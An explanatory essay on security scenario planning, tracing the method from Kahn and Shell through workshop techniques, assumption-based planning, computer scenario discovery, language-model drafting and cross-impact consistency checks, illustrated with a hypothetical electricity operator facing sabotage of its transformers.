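# Scenario planning for security threats: what makes a scenario coherent and how scenarios are used

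## What is a scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

A scenario is a simplified, internally consistent account of how events may unfold from a stated starting point. Governments, armed forces and companies usually write several scenarios at once to prepare for futures they cannot predict. A forecast gives an outcome with a date and a probability.

The same danger can be presented as a forecast or as a scenario. A forecaster in the early 1960s might have estimated a one in a hundred chance of a nuclear explosion at an American air base before 1970. *The Future of Scenarios* (Galison, 2014) quotes a Cold War scenario that starts after a nuclear bomb has destroyed a Strategic Air Command base near Mobile, Alabama, and killed 50,000 people. The president learns that the location fits an accident or sabotage, and that an enemy bomb is only slightly likely. Officers and politicians playing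 the parts then have to decide what to do. One could extend the story so that the president sends the bombers up, Soviet radar operators see them, and the leaders in Moscow have to decide how to respond with less information than he has.

A budget officer could use the one-in-a-hundred figure to decide how much to spend on safeguards, but it would not help the president in the first hour after the explosion. Working through the scenario shows him which questions he cannot answer, and that is useful even if no bomb ever goes off.

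### What the definitions have in common

Herman Kahn, the strategist who brought the word "scenario" into defence planning, wrote in 1962 that a scenario comes from trying to describe a hypothetical sequence of events in more or less detail. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and his colleague Anthony Wiener added that a scenario's purpose is to direct attention to causes and decision points.

A dialogue by Kahn, which Galison reprints, shows what Kahn meant by a point of decision. A Soviet general assures Premier Khrushchev that a surprise attack has a good chance of succeeding with little loss. Khrushchev instead imagines telephoning the order to fire and reaching an officer who pretends that the line is bad, and who finally thanks him for saying "Don't fire!" The story includes the officer's choice, which the general's calculation left out.

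Since then, writers on the subject have produced so many definitions that complaining about them has become a habit. Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, checked whether the complaint is fair. They searched a library of reports, books and articles going back to 1967 for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", found 405 passages, and kept 77 that really defined the term. They then counted the words and sorted the most frequent ones into groups. Six features emerged:

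- A scenario concerns the future.
- It deals with the outside world, which its users do not control.
- It is possible and plausible.
- It takes the form of a story or description.
- It belongs to a set.
- It differs from the other members of that set in ways that matter.

The 77 definitions in Spaniol and Rowland's count overlap enough to work with. The word "future" alone appears in 53 of them. But this overlap does not fully support their conclusion that the field is not confused at all, because the definitions come mainly from one school of practice, which grew up around the oil company Shell, and two people can both write "plausible" and mean different things by it.

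They also turn the six features into a series of questions that a text must pass, one after another, to count as a scenario. The Alabama explosion passes the first four and fails the fifth because it is not part of a set. That seems too strict for security work, where a team may have time for only one story. It makes more sense to call a single account a scenario and a group of them a scenario set. The first question, which asks whether the text is about the future, is also narrower than Kahn's use of the word. His definition does not mention the future, and he rewrote past episodes such as Pearl Harbor and the Munich crisis as scenarios so that planners could practise on them.

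Hughes reviewed how scholars classify scenarios and found that most agree a scenario describes a sequence of events over time. By this definition, a description of a city without power in 2035 is a scenario only if it includes the events that led to the outage.

### The five criteria

Practitioners judge each scenario by four criteria and the set of scenarios by a fifth. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) had to state these criteria precisely in *Polyscene* because they were writing a program that generates scenarios and rejects the ones that fail.

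A scenario is *plausible* if it could happen, even if it is unlikely. Practitioners disagree about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios at all. Whether a scenario seems plausible also depends on who is judging. Around 1990 the US Department of Energy gathered futurists to imagine how people might accidentally break into a nuclear waste store in New Mexico during the next 10,000 years. As Galison recounts, the first danger on one team's list was a feminist society in 2091, in which a mining company reads and understands the warning markers but does not believe them. The team pointed out that it had built the story from ideas already in print, but appearing in print is a weak test of whether something could happen. The choice of threat probably reflects the team's worries more than anything about the waste.

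*Internal consistency* means that all parts of a scenario can be true together. Abdelwahed and colleagues give the example of an oil embargo that works only while the exporting countries act together. A scenario in which the exporters fall out but the embargo continues contradicts itself, even if each event looks reasonable on its own. Analysts have formal methods for finding such contradictions.

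A *relevant* scenario bears on a decision its users face, so relevance depends on the audience. The Alabama explosion is relevant to a president but hardly at all to a port manager.

A *challenging* scenario goes against what the organisation expects. This makes it harder to keep plausible, since people tend to dismiss what they do not expect. Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at Shell in the 1970s, writes in *Scenarios* (1985) that managers reject the whole exercise if every scenario looks alien to them. He therefore always included one "surprise-free" scenario close to their existing view, although in his experience such a future rarely arrives.

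The fifth criterion is *difference*, which means that the scenarios in a set should differ in structure and not just in degree. Wack criticized sets in which oil costs $20 a barrel in one scenario and $40 in another, because managers already knew that the price was uncertain and learned nothing from seeing two values of it. The security equivalent would be one attack described twice with different casualty figures. An accident at the Alabama base, sabotage by an insider and an enemy strike would make a better set, because each would require a different response from the president.

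### Projections, contingency plans and threat models

A trend projection carries present tendencies forward. Kahn and Wiener's article in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967) makes an elaborate one, covering population, income and technology for the following thirty-three years. To do so, they had to rule out invasion, revolution, depression, famine and new mass movements. They listed what had happened between 1900 and 1933, including a world war, the fall of five major dynasties and the Great Depression, and judged that hardly anyone speculating in 1900 would have predicted most of it. They wrote that a third of a century without many surprises would itself be very surprising. They recommended the projection to sceptics mainly as a norm to compare other futures with.

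Wack objects that people come to depend on forecasts because they are often right. Forecasts work as long as tomorrow resembles today, but they fail at the big shifts, when a correct forecast would be most useful. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent American forecasters was for the economy to grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 per cent.

Scenario writers still need to make some predictions. Wack gives the example of a heavy monsoon over the upper Ganges. Once the rain has fallen, we can predict that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days after that, and Benares two days later. He calls these predetermined elements, meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet arrived. A good set of scenarios holds these elements fixed and varies only what is uncertain,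 because planners who treat everything as uncertain waste effort on futures that cannot occur.

People easily confuse scenarios with two other documents that security organisations have, contingency plans and threat models. A contingency plan is a set of instructions for an event already identified. For the Alabama base, it would name the officer who takes command, the roads to close and the hospitals to alert. A threat model lists who might attack what, and how, such as a saboteur with access to the weapons store or a foreign bomber crew. Neither document follows a sequence of events, as a scenario does. A scenario writer can take one threat from the model and follow how each side responds, and may discover that the contingency plan relies on a telephone exchange that the explosion has destroyed.

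### From RAND to Shell

Scenario planning began with the study of nuclear war. Kahn worked from 1948 to 1961 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that grew out of an Air Force project on future intercontinental war. In the 1950s he laid out alternative paths to a war with the Soviet Union. Millett (2014) recounts in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenerios* that Kahn convinced the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes, some better than others. Ordinary forecasting was little help because there was no record of thermonuclear war to extrapolate from. Kahn also argued that writing a story forces the analyst to deal with details and personalities that a mathematical treatment leaves out.

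The word "scenario" came from the theatre, where it meant the outline of a play and the instructions for staging it. In one account that Spaniol and Rowland cite, the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the word, and Herman Kahn liked it because it emphasized making a story more than forecasting. Kahn's critics saw him as a cynical cold warrior. His best-known book, *On Thermonuclear War*, estimated casualties in hypothetical wars. FARSIGHT's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* notes that the book also described how ordinary people would live and rebuild afterwards.

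Wack was working for Shell's French company when he and his colleagues took up Kahn's approach. They combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and French regulation of the oil market, and got four scenarios that led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. Senior managers could not draw a decision from a later set for the whole Shell group either, even though each scenario was internally consistent and the set covered a wide range of futures.

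Wack's team then switched to studying the oil-producing countries one by one, asking what each government would want. Iran's reserves would start to fall within the decade, so Iran would gain more from higher prices than from higher output. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could sensibly spend, and would do better to leave oil in the ground. No country had both ample reserves and ample use for the money, so none had a motive to pump as much as the consuming nations were counting on.

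In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two families. In the first family, oil supply is disrupted in 1975, when the producers' price agreement with the oil companies comes up for renegotiation. The second family assumes that there will be enough oil, and the team wrote it largely to show managers what they would have to believe to expect this. One scenario in this family, called "three miracles", required large discoveries in every oil province at once, producers willing to deplete their reserves for their customers' benefit, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity.

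By 1973 the team regarded the disruption as certain, but Wack acknowledges that they did not know when it would come, how far prices would rise or how governments and companies would react. To allow for the uncertain timing, they ran three simulations, with the shock coming before, during and after an economic downturn.

In October 1973, Egypt and Israel went to war, and an oil embargo followed. Shell's planners had foreseen the tight market, the producers' motives and a sharp rise in prices, but their 1972 scenarios put the disruption about two years too late. The scenarios also didn't include the war. As Abdelwahed and colleagues point out, they were about producer revenues and oil supply.

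Shell also seems to have been only partly ready. Wack estimates that after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard. He thinks the 1973 scenarios were more effective, but adds that the events of October 1973 converted any managers who still had doubts. Nearly all of this comes from Wack, writing twelve years later about a project he had led, so his admissions of failure are easier to trust than his account of its success.

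The experience led Wack to stop aiming for a well-documented view of the future and try instead to change how managers saw the world, since those who kept their old view would go on making the old decisions. Harvard Business Review (2013) likewise holds that scenario planning in Shell's style was never really about prediction. Faubion, in *Scenarios*, warns against treating Wack as Kahn's disciple because Kahn's work often came close to prediction and sometimes crossed over into it. In their 1967 article, for example, Kahn and Wiener built a "Standard World" from the most likely developments and called it their least improbable future.

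Scenario practice has since divided into three main traditions, which Crawford's *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology* distinguishes by the kind of future practitioners look for. The plausibility-based tradition, intuitive logics, comes from Shell, and its practitioners work in groups to develop several futures that could happen. The preference-based tradition, *la prospective*, began in France with Gaston Berger and starts from the future that people want. In the probability-based tradition, analysts extend existing trends, adjust them for events that might change their course, and estimate how likely each event is.

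## How are scenarios built, and which assumptions drive them?

Most teams build scenarios in a workshop. They start from a decision and list the drivers that could affect it, meaning the factors whose values separate one future from another. They then pick the two drivers that matter most and are hardest to predict. Two drivers with two values each give four combinations, and the team writes a story for each. In other methods, the team starts from an existing plan and looks for what would make it fail.

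### The workshop method

In a hypothetical example, the board of an electricity operator has to decide how many spare transformers to buy. Agents of a hostile neighbouring country have already damaged two of the operator's substations. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, and delivery can take a year or more.

A full scenario exercise takes between two weeks and several months. Mitchell's *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist* shortens this to ten hours over two days for officers who cannot spare more time. Twelve to fifteen people from different specialisms take part, and a facilitator, a recorder and two subject experts run the sessions. The operator could use the same timetable.

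The group first agrees on the decision and writes it as a question. Mitchell warns that a broad question produces vague scenarios, so "How many spare transformers should we hold, and where?" is better than "What is the future of grid security?" The question also needs a time horizon. Mitchell suggests five years, which suits the operator because a transformer ordered now would arrive early enough to make a difference.

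Participants then identify the drivers. Each person writes three short notes under each of five headings: social, technological, environmental, economic and political. Fifteen people produce 225 notes. The participants read the notes aloud one by one and stick them on the wall, which gives quieter members an equal hearing. The operator's notes might include an election in the neighbouring state, cheap drones, the price of copper and the retirement of experienced engineers.

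The group then merges similar notes and rates each driver for importance and uncertainty. The retirement of engineers is important but fairly predictable, since the operator knows how old its staff are. It belongs in all four scenarios, as one of Wack's predetermined elements. Three drivers come out as both important and uncertain:

- relations with the hostile state
- how often its agents attack
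- repair capacity, meaning how quickly manufacturers and neighbouring operators could supply transformers and crews

Participants can settle the first of these by drawing on research into the causes of war rather than on instinct. Heath and Lane (2019) recommend this in *Science-Based Scenario Design*, where they find that security scenarios often rest on unsupported assumptions. They point out, for example, that disputes tend to draw in other states and crises tend to come in series. If the operator's team wrote a scenario with one crisis followed by years of calm, the team would need to explain why this neighbour is different.

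The team now has to choose two drivers to cross. Relations and repair capacity are a better pair than relations and attack frequency, which usually move together. The group would struggle to write a scenario with warm relations and constant attacks, and Mitchell also warns that similar axes give similar scenarios. Each group can instead work out how often attacks would come in its own scenario.

| Scenario | Relations | Repair capacity | Attacks | Meaning for the decision |
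|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet Border | Improve | Good | Rare | Two spares are enough |
| Long Queue | Improve | Poor | Rare, but one loss takes years to replace | More spares, mainly against accidents |
| Running Repairs | Worsen | Good | Frequent and small | Crews matter more than spares |
| Empty Yard | Worsen | Poor | Fewer, aimed at transformers | Spares decide how long cities stay dark |

Small groups draw lots for a scenario and write its story, with characters, a conflict and an order of events. The group with Empty Yard might write that the two countries expel each other's diplomats in the first year. In the second year, a drone wrecks a transformer outside a large city, and the operator installs one of its two spares. The manufacturer quotes thirty months for a replacement because power companies across the continent are ordering too. The neighbour's intelligence officers learn of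 the shortage from the trade press. In the third winter, their agents attack transformers in two cities on the same night, and the operator has to choose which city gets the last spare.

Once the scenarios are written, the team tests its current plan against each one and sorts the possible responses. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025) distinguishes "no regret" moves, which make sense in every scenario, from options, which cost a little now and keep a larger choice open. Adopting one standard transformer design would help the operator in all four scenarios, because any spare would fit most of its substations. Buying six spares pays off only if repair capacity is poor. The operator could instead pay a manufacturer to reserve production slots and decide later whether to use them.

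Schoemaker and Phadnis report that the chemical producer Alchemy sorted its plans in this way around 2011, using four scenarios for its supply chain in Asia. By mid-2014, projects that suited most of the scenarios were progressing smoothly, and managers were suspending those that suited only one. The managers therefore used the scenarios, though we cannot tell from this whether they suspended the right projects. At an American water utility, by contrast, planners gave operational managers a varied set of scenarios, and most of the managers did not know what to do with them. When someone proposed another exercise ten years later, few people wanted to join.

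The last step is to choose signposts, which are observable events showing that a scenario is beginning or that an assumption is failing. For Empty Yard, signposts would include a quoted delivery time of more than two years and the arrest of agents who had been photographing transformers. Someone has to check the signposts regularly. At the US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, fifteen experts met every quarter to cut a list of about 100 signals to the 20 or 30 most relevant, which they then debated with managers. Schoemaker and Phadnis say this helped the agency notice early that companies were slowing their use of radio tags for tracking goods.

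People can also misread a signpost. On 7 December 1941 a submarine captain returning to Pearl Harbor heard explosions on shore and told his lieutenant commander that they must be from blasting for the new road to Honolulu. He was still thinking as he would in peacetime. Events that fit none of the scenarios also deserve attention, because they may mean that the set is out of date.

In Mitchell's short version, the group hears all four stories, picks one by consensus, and bases its recommendations on that one alone. The operator should probably not copy this step. It saves time, but it leaves the planners preparing for a single future again, and a group choosing by consensus is likely to pick the story it finds most comfortable.

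### An adversary who adapts

The operator could use the method described so far to prepare for storms, but a hostile state, unlike a storm, can target the substations that are hardest to repair. Dowse, in *Scenario Planning Methodology for Future Conflict*, urges Australian defence planners to treat a threat as more than a set of variables. The adversary makes its own plans and picks its methods partly by looking for weaknesses in the defence.

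Dowse gives the first Gulf War as an example. The quick victory in 1991 left the United States and its allies too confident that precise conventional weapons would keep them ahead. Their rivals studied the war and looked for ways to avoid a similar fight. Some turned to grey-zone activity, meaning hostile acts that stay below the threshold of war. Dowse expects adversaries to design such acts around what the defender will tolerate and how it will respond.

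A security scenario therefore has to include what the adversary wants, what it can do, and how it would react to the defender's response. If the operator fills its yard with spare transformers, the neighbour's agents may attack the repair crews or the railway that carries the transformers. If the operator posts guards at the large substations, the agents may damage the small ones and make it look like an accident. This reasoning could continue indefinitely, because each side can try to anticipate what the other anticipates. Dowse accepts that planners must simplify. For a workshop, two or three moves on each side are probably enough, since after that the participants are mostly guessing.

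Dowse also describes a way to search deliberately for the adversary's best move. Brandon Pincombe and his colleagues at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group write down a strategy, then alter the scenario until the strategy fails. The operator could start with an attack on one substation, which two spares can handle. It could then add a second substation on the same night, followed by a strike that closes the port where replacements arrive. The plan fails if a third loss comes before the port reopens, so the operator knows what it has to prevent or prepare for.

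Scenarios depend on who helps build them. Pincombe's team consulted Australian Army participants about land warfare to develop six dimensions for its scenarios. Dowse doubts that these dimensions are enough for conflicts in which one side mainly attacks information. He also notes that insiders tend to reinforce existing practices, while outsiders may not know what the forces can do. The operator has a similar problem. A group of electrical engineers will think of many ways to break a transformer, but they may not consider that a false rumour about a week-long blackout could empty the petrol stations.

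### Finding the assumptions that hold up a plan

The operator's board may already have a plan and want to know where it is weak. The US Army was in that position at the end of the Cold War. Its planners had extended current trends into a most likely future, but after the Soviet empire collapsed, no single future was very likely. RAND researchers developed assumption-based planning in response. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) explains that planners start from what they can know, which is the plan's assumptions.

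*Assumption-Based Planning* defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies a plan, and calls it important if its failure would lead to significant changes in the plan. Dewar's later book of the same title uses the clearer term "load-bearing". An assumption can be very important to an organisation without being load-bearing. For example, the Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations and spent a lot of money preparing to do so, but it could carry on in much the same way if it once had to fight alone. Its assumption that its long-range weapons would work was load-bearing, because its whole concept of operations depended on them.

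To find such assumptions, the planners read the documents and interview the people who wrote them. Dewar and colleagues advise looking for statements that reflect a choice. "We will stress offensive operations" implies that something about the world makes attack better than defence, while "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" implies very little, because no army would choose the opposite. In the Army's case they identified 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. In the sample of the list that they printed, they judged only the implicit assumptions to be arguably load-bearing. This is a single case, but it suggests that a plan's load-bearing assumptions are not always the ones it states openly.

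Suppose the operator plans to keep two spare transformers at the central depot. The plan works only if the attackers destroy no more than two transformers before a replacement arrives and the roads from the depot stay open, but nobody has written down either assumption.

The planners then ask which load-bearing assumptions could fail within the time horizon because of any plausible change. For the Army study, Dewar and colleagues asked experts to imagine that they had been asleep for thirty years. The experts could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before saying what the Army's role now was. Their questions showed which changes they thought would matter. For example, they asked whether the United States was still acting as the world's policeman and whether there had been breakthroughs in weapons. Sixteen people began the exercise and fourteen finished it, all of them at RAND, though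 almost half were serving officers. The researchers then matched these possible changes to the assumptions by discussion, and they admit that they have no systematic procedure for that step.

Every vulnerable assumption needs a signpost, which should be clear and hard for an opponent to fake. Finding one can be difficult. In one future in the Army study, the United Nations took over peacekeeping from the United States, but the planners could not name any one event that would prove this was happening, so they decided to treat each UN intervention as one more piece of evidence.

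The planners also choose two kinds of action. A shaping action makes an assumption more likely to hold, or occasionally makes it fail when that would be better for the organisation. A hedging action prepares the organisation for the assumption failing. Dewar explains the difference with a man who plans to drive to dinner in an unreliable car. Getting the car repaired is shaping, and asking a neighbour whether he could borrow theirs is hedging. For the operator, building walls around its transformers would be shaping, and arranging to lease mobile transformers would be hedging.

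Dewar and colleagues recommend finding hedges by writing a scenario in which an assumption has already failed and working out what the organisation would wish it had done. In their example, Shell's platform for the Troll gas field in the North Atlantic would cost billions of dollars and depended on high gas prices. European countries had informally agreed to leave no more than 35 per cent of their market open to Soviet gas. Shell's planners imagined a "Greening of Russia", in which the Soviet Union opened up, the limit disappeared and prices fell. They treated the rise of reformers such as Mikhail Gorbachev as a signpost. As hedges, Shell worked to make the platform cheaper and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices did fall, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

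No organisation can afford every action at once, so planners decide which to take now by comparing how long each action takes with how much warning they will get. If the operator learns that the neighbour's agents have started attacking several sites in one night, it may have only weeks before they do the same to its own substations. A new transformer takes two years, so the operator has to order it before any warning arrives. Hiring contract repair crews might take two weeks, so that decision can wait until the warning comes.

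Building a scenario from a broken assumption has an advantage over the four-quadrant workshop. Dewar argues that planners often commission well-researched scenarios that are hard to relate to their own problems, but a scenario built this way is automatically relevant. This approach also treats each danger separately, whereas a plan for one worst case combines all the failures, so planners can't tell which precautions to drop when one danger fades.

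The weakness of this method is that planners may never notice the assumption that matters most. A whole government can share it, as when the UK expected the next pandemic to be influenza. Dewar and colleagues write that nothing can prove a planning method's value in the short term, and they judge theirs a success by a low standard, which is that Army planners used it. Dewar's later examples are also ambiguous. In one, his team told a manufacturer in late 2000 that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished.

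Intelligence analysts use a similar technique called the key assumptions check. They write down their current judgement and list everything that must be true for it to hold, including unstated assumptions. For each item, they ask why they believe it and what would make it false. The standard teaching example is the hunt for the Washington sniper in October 2002. The killers were two black males in a blue car, but many investigators and commentators had pictured a white man acting alone and driving a white van.

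The key assumptions check tests a judgement about the world, whereas assumption-based planning tests a plan of action. An analyst might conclude that the neighbour will not attack this winter and find that this rests on the belief that its leaders want to avoid open war. If the belief looks weak, the analyst lowers confidence in the judgement or looks for more evidence. The operator must also decide what to buy. It could use both methods, and the planners could draw on the analyst's list of doubtful beliefs for possible changes to consider.

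### Searching thousands of futures

People in a workshop can think through perhaps four to six futures, while a computer can run a plan through thousands. In scenario discovery, analysts build a simulation, vary the uncertain inputs, record where the plan fails, and then use an algorithm to find what the failures have in common. "Scenario" has a narrower meaning in this method than in the rest of the field. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) defines it as a region, or "box", in the space of possible inputs, such as all the runs in which attacks are frequent and deliveries are slow. Someone still has to add a sequence of events to turn the box into a story.

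Suppose the operator's analysts run the two-spares plan through 1,000 simulated futures. They count a run as a failure if 100,000 customers lose power for more than a week, which happens in 200 runs. The algorithm finds that many failures share two conditions: replacements take more than twenty months to arrive, and the attackers hit several sites at once. Both conditions hold in 150 runs, and the plan fails in 120 of those.

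Analysts use two numbers to judge the result:

- Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the conditions found. Here it is 120 out of 200, or 60 per cent.
- Density is the share of runs inside the conditions that fail. Here it is 120 out of 150, or 80 per cent.

When these conditions are not met, the plan fails in only 80 of 850 runs, or about 9 per cent. The board therefore has a short description of when the plan is more likely to fail, but that description covers little more than half of the failures.

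The analysts could try to catch more failures by loosening the first condition to fifteen months. Perhaps 300 runs would then qualify, 170 of them failures. Coverage would rise to 85 per cent, but density would drop to 57 per cent, and the warning would be wrong almost as often as right. The RAND researcher Robert Lempert adds a third measure, interpretability, which requires the scenarios and their driving forces to be few enough for people to understand.

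One common algorithm, the patient rule induction method, starts with a box around all the runs. It repeatedly trims the thin slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures in the box. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to a software package, includes an example with 882 runs, of which 89 are of interest. The algorithm arrives at a box of 45 runs, all of them of interest, so its density is 100 per cent. However, its coverage is only about 51 per cent of the runs of interest, and a planner would have to remember six conditions to use it. A looser box with two conditions might be more useful in a meeting.

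Defence researchers have tried the approach on a problem much like the operator's. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (2016) tests different stocks of air-launched munitions against many thousands of possible twenty-year series of military campaigns. The aim is to find a stock that does well over a wide range of threats and budgets, even if it is not the best for any one war. Robust decision making, a broader method that includes scenario discovery, has the same aim. RAND's *Air Force Capability Development Planning* describes this broader method in four steps: framing the decision, generating cases, finding the plan's vulnerabilities and weighing the trade-offs.

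Analysts choose which values to try and may deliberately include many unlikely ones, so a plan that fails in 200 of 1,000 runs does not necessarily have a 20 per cent chance of failing. The results also depend on what the builders included in the simulation. If targets are picked at random, for example, the simulation will not show what happens when attackers learn where the spares are. It helps to look for such moves in a workshop first and then build them into the simulation.

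### Drafting with language models

Several companies now use language models to speed up the slower parts of this work. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, describes two of them, the Finnish food company Fazer and the British insurer Unum Limited. Both started from the "ghost scenario", the article's term for the future that an organisation's leaders assume without saying so. The electricity operator's ghost scenario might be that attacks will come one at a time and manufacturers will deliver within a year.

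At both companies, people identified the assumptions and then used models to help challenge them. Fazer's planners interviewed senior managers, listed 15 assumptions and worked with the management team to choose three or four to focus on. Unum's strategy team surveyed and interviewed executives to compile its list. It then told a model to act as an expert scenario planner and give arguments for and against an assumption, with links to sources.

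At Unum's workshop in February 2025, participants received cards with opposing claims, such as that AI would create skilled jobs or that it would destroy jobs on a large scale. They had to work out a sequence of events leading to one set of outcomes by 2040. That date was ten years beyond the company's strategy, because a longer horizon encouraged broader thinking. A language model then turned the results into stories about life in Britain, and the team made three-minute videos from them. Fazer's planners used a language model to expand workshop descriptions of 200 to 300 words. They also asked it for a second opinion on each one, including reasons that future might be implausible.

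Fazer's managers had seen climate change mainly as a matter of cutting the company's own emissions. In the climate scenario, they considered what would happen if those efforts fell short and the crops they depended on failed. The company gained this wider view from the exercise as a whole, and the article does not separate the model's contribution from that of the twenty senior staff who attended the workshop.

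Ramirez and colleagues estimate that the models cut the time to produce the stories and videos by 50 per cent at Fazer and 40 per cent at Unum. Two of the four authors work for the companies, and no second team did the same job by hand for comparison. The savings apply to writing up the scenarios, which is not the hardest part. Both companies checked the models' output, Unum by going back to the original sources and Fazer by asking outside experts to review the descriptions.

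It is less clear whether a language model improves the thinking. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Kanis and colleagues in which using a model substantially changed how broadly and deeply people pictured a strategic problem, but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate, particularly when they were short of time. This is fairly encouraging for scenario work, since a team wants to consider more futures. But a model may also lead the team to futures that many people have already written about, like those the nuclear waste team in New Mexico produced.

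The electricity operator would have to be more careful than a food company or an insurer, because a list of the assumptions its plan depends on would also show an attacker what to target. It should not paste that list into a service it does not control. It could ask an outside model general questions, such as what delays transformer deliveries, and keep the locations of its spares and the weak points of its grid on an internal system.

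## What makes a scenario coherent, and how can that be checked?

A scenario is coherent when the values of its drivers are compatible, its events can happen in the order told, and each actor has a reason for what it does.

A story can meet two of these demands and fail the third. In Empty Yard, the electricity operator waits thirty months for a transformer because power companies across the continent are ordering too. If the writer adds that those companies have warehouses full of spare transformers, the parts no longer fit together, because the companies would not be ordering more. Suppose instead that the neighbour's agents choose their targets in the second year, using a trade press article published in the third. Each event is possible, but they cannot happen in that order. Or the neighbour's leaders might order the attack in the same week that they ask the operator's government to lift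 sanctions. They could do both, but the writer would have to explain their reasons.

A careful reader will catch such mistakes in four stories, but a dozen drivers produce too many combinations for anyone to read through, so analysts use formal methods. Most of these methods address only the first demand.

### Checking drivers in pairs

The simplest method, morphological analysis, compares two drivers at a time. The team lists each driver with its possible values in a table called a morphological box. A combination consists of one value from each driver. The team then checks every pair of values, marks the pairs that cannot occur together, and discards any combination that contains a marked pair.

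The operator has three drivers with two values each. Relations with the neighbour are tense or calm, repair capacity is ample or thin, and attacks are frequent or rare. That makes eight combinations and twelve pairs of values to check. The team would probably mark only one pair as inconsistent, calm relations with frequent attacks, which removes two combinations and leaves six.

Pairwise checking saves more work as the number of drivers grows. *Socio-technical energy scenarios* (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues, 2020) reports that energy researchers typically use 10 to 20 drivers with two to four values each. Ten drivers with three values each make 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs, and ruling out one pair removes 6,561 combinations.

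However, three values can clash even when any two of them fit. Suppose the operator can afford any two of guards, extra transformers and a second control room, but not all three. The combination of all three would still pass a pairwise check, because every pair in it is affordable.

Two values can also be compatible for only a short time. In the worst case, relations are tense, capacity is thin and attacks are frequent. Each pair of these values is compatible, so the scenario passes. But an operator that keeps losing transformers will normally buy more of them and hire crews, which adds capacity. The team can't record this in a morphological analysis, because it only covers whether two values can coexist, not whether one pushes the other to change.

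### Cross-impact balance

Cross-impact balance adds up the effects that drivers have on one another. Analysts had been recording experts' judgements of these effects in matrices since 1968, but critics objected to basing complex calculations on such judgements. In 2001, Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed cross-impact balance, which needs only addition and comparison. His paper *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) sets out the rules.

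The team rates how strongly each value of each driver directly promotes or hinders each value of the other drivers. Scores usually run from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes), with 0 for no direct influence. The team should leave out indirect effects because the calculation adds them later, and including them here would count them twice.

Here is an invented set of judgements for the operator. Tense relations promote frequent attacks (+2) and ample repair capacity (+1), because the board becomes more willing to pay for it. Calm relations promote rare attacks (+2) and thin capacity (+1), because the board lets it decline. Thin capacity encourages frequent attacks (+1), because each loss does more damage, while ample capacity discourages them (+1 for rare attacks). Frequent attacks promote tense relations (+2) and ample capacity (+1), because the operator builds more. Rare attacks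 promote calm relations (+1) and thin capacity (+1). Capacity does not affect relations.

The opposite value always gets the opposite sign, so tense relations score −2 for rare attacks. Weimer-Jehle recommends balancing the scores this way, though the method also works without it. Each row of the table shows how one value affects the values of the other drivers.

| | Tense | Calm | Ample | Thin | Frequent | Rare |
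|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tense relations** | | | +1 | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| **Calm relations** | | | −1 | +1 | −2 | +2 |
| **Ample capacity** | 0 | 0 | | | −1 | +1 |
| **Thin capacity** | 0 | 0 | | | +1 | −1 |
| **Frequent attacks** | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 | | |
| **Rare attacks** | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | | |

To test a combination, the team takes the three rows for its chosen values and adds them up column by column. The combination is consistent if, for every driver, the chosen value scores at least as high as each alternative. A tie counts as a pass. In symbols, let zᵢ be the value chosen for driver i, and let C(zᵢ, l) be its influence on value l of driver j. The combination is consistent if, for every driver j and every value l that it could take,

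Σᵢ C(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ C(zᵢ, l).

One possible combination is tense relations, ample capacity and frequent attacks. Tense relations score +2 from frequent attacks, against −2 for calm relations, so relations pass. Ample capacity scores +1 from tense relations and +1 from frequent attacks, a total of +2 against −2 for thin capacity. Frequent attacks score +2 from tense relations and −1 from ample capacity, a total of +1 against −1 for rare attacks. All three drivers pass, so the combination is consistent.

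The next table gives the score of the chosen value for each driver in all eight combinations. Each driver has only two values with opposite scores, so a chosen value passes if it scores zero or more.

| Combination | Relations | Capacity | Attacks | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense, ample, frequent | +2 | +2 | +1 | Yes |
| Tense, thin, frequent | +2 | −2 | +3 | No |
| Tense, ample, rare | −1 | 0 | −1 | No |
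| Tense, thin, rare | −1 | 0 | −3 | No |
| Calm, ample, frequent | −2 | 0 | −3 | No |
| Calm, thin, frequent | −2 | 0 | −1 | No |
| Calm, ample, rare | +1 | −2 | +3 | No |
| Calm, thin, rare | +1 | +2 | +1 | Yes |

Only two combinations remain, and they match two of the four workshop scenarios, Running Repairs (tense, ample, frequent) and Long Queue (calm, thin, rare). Quiet Border fails because, on these judgements, nobody pays for ample capacity in peacetime. Empty Yard fails whether attacks are frequent or rare.

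The worst case combines tense relations, thin capacity and frequent attacks. Relations and attacks pass the coherence check easily, but capacity fails because the team assumed that the operator would respond to tension and attacks by building more.

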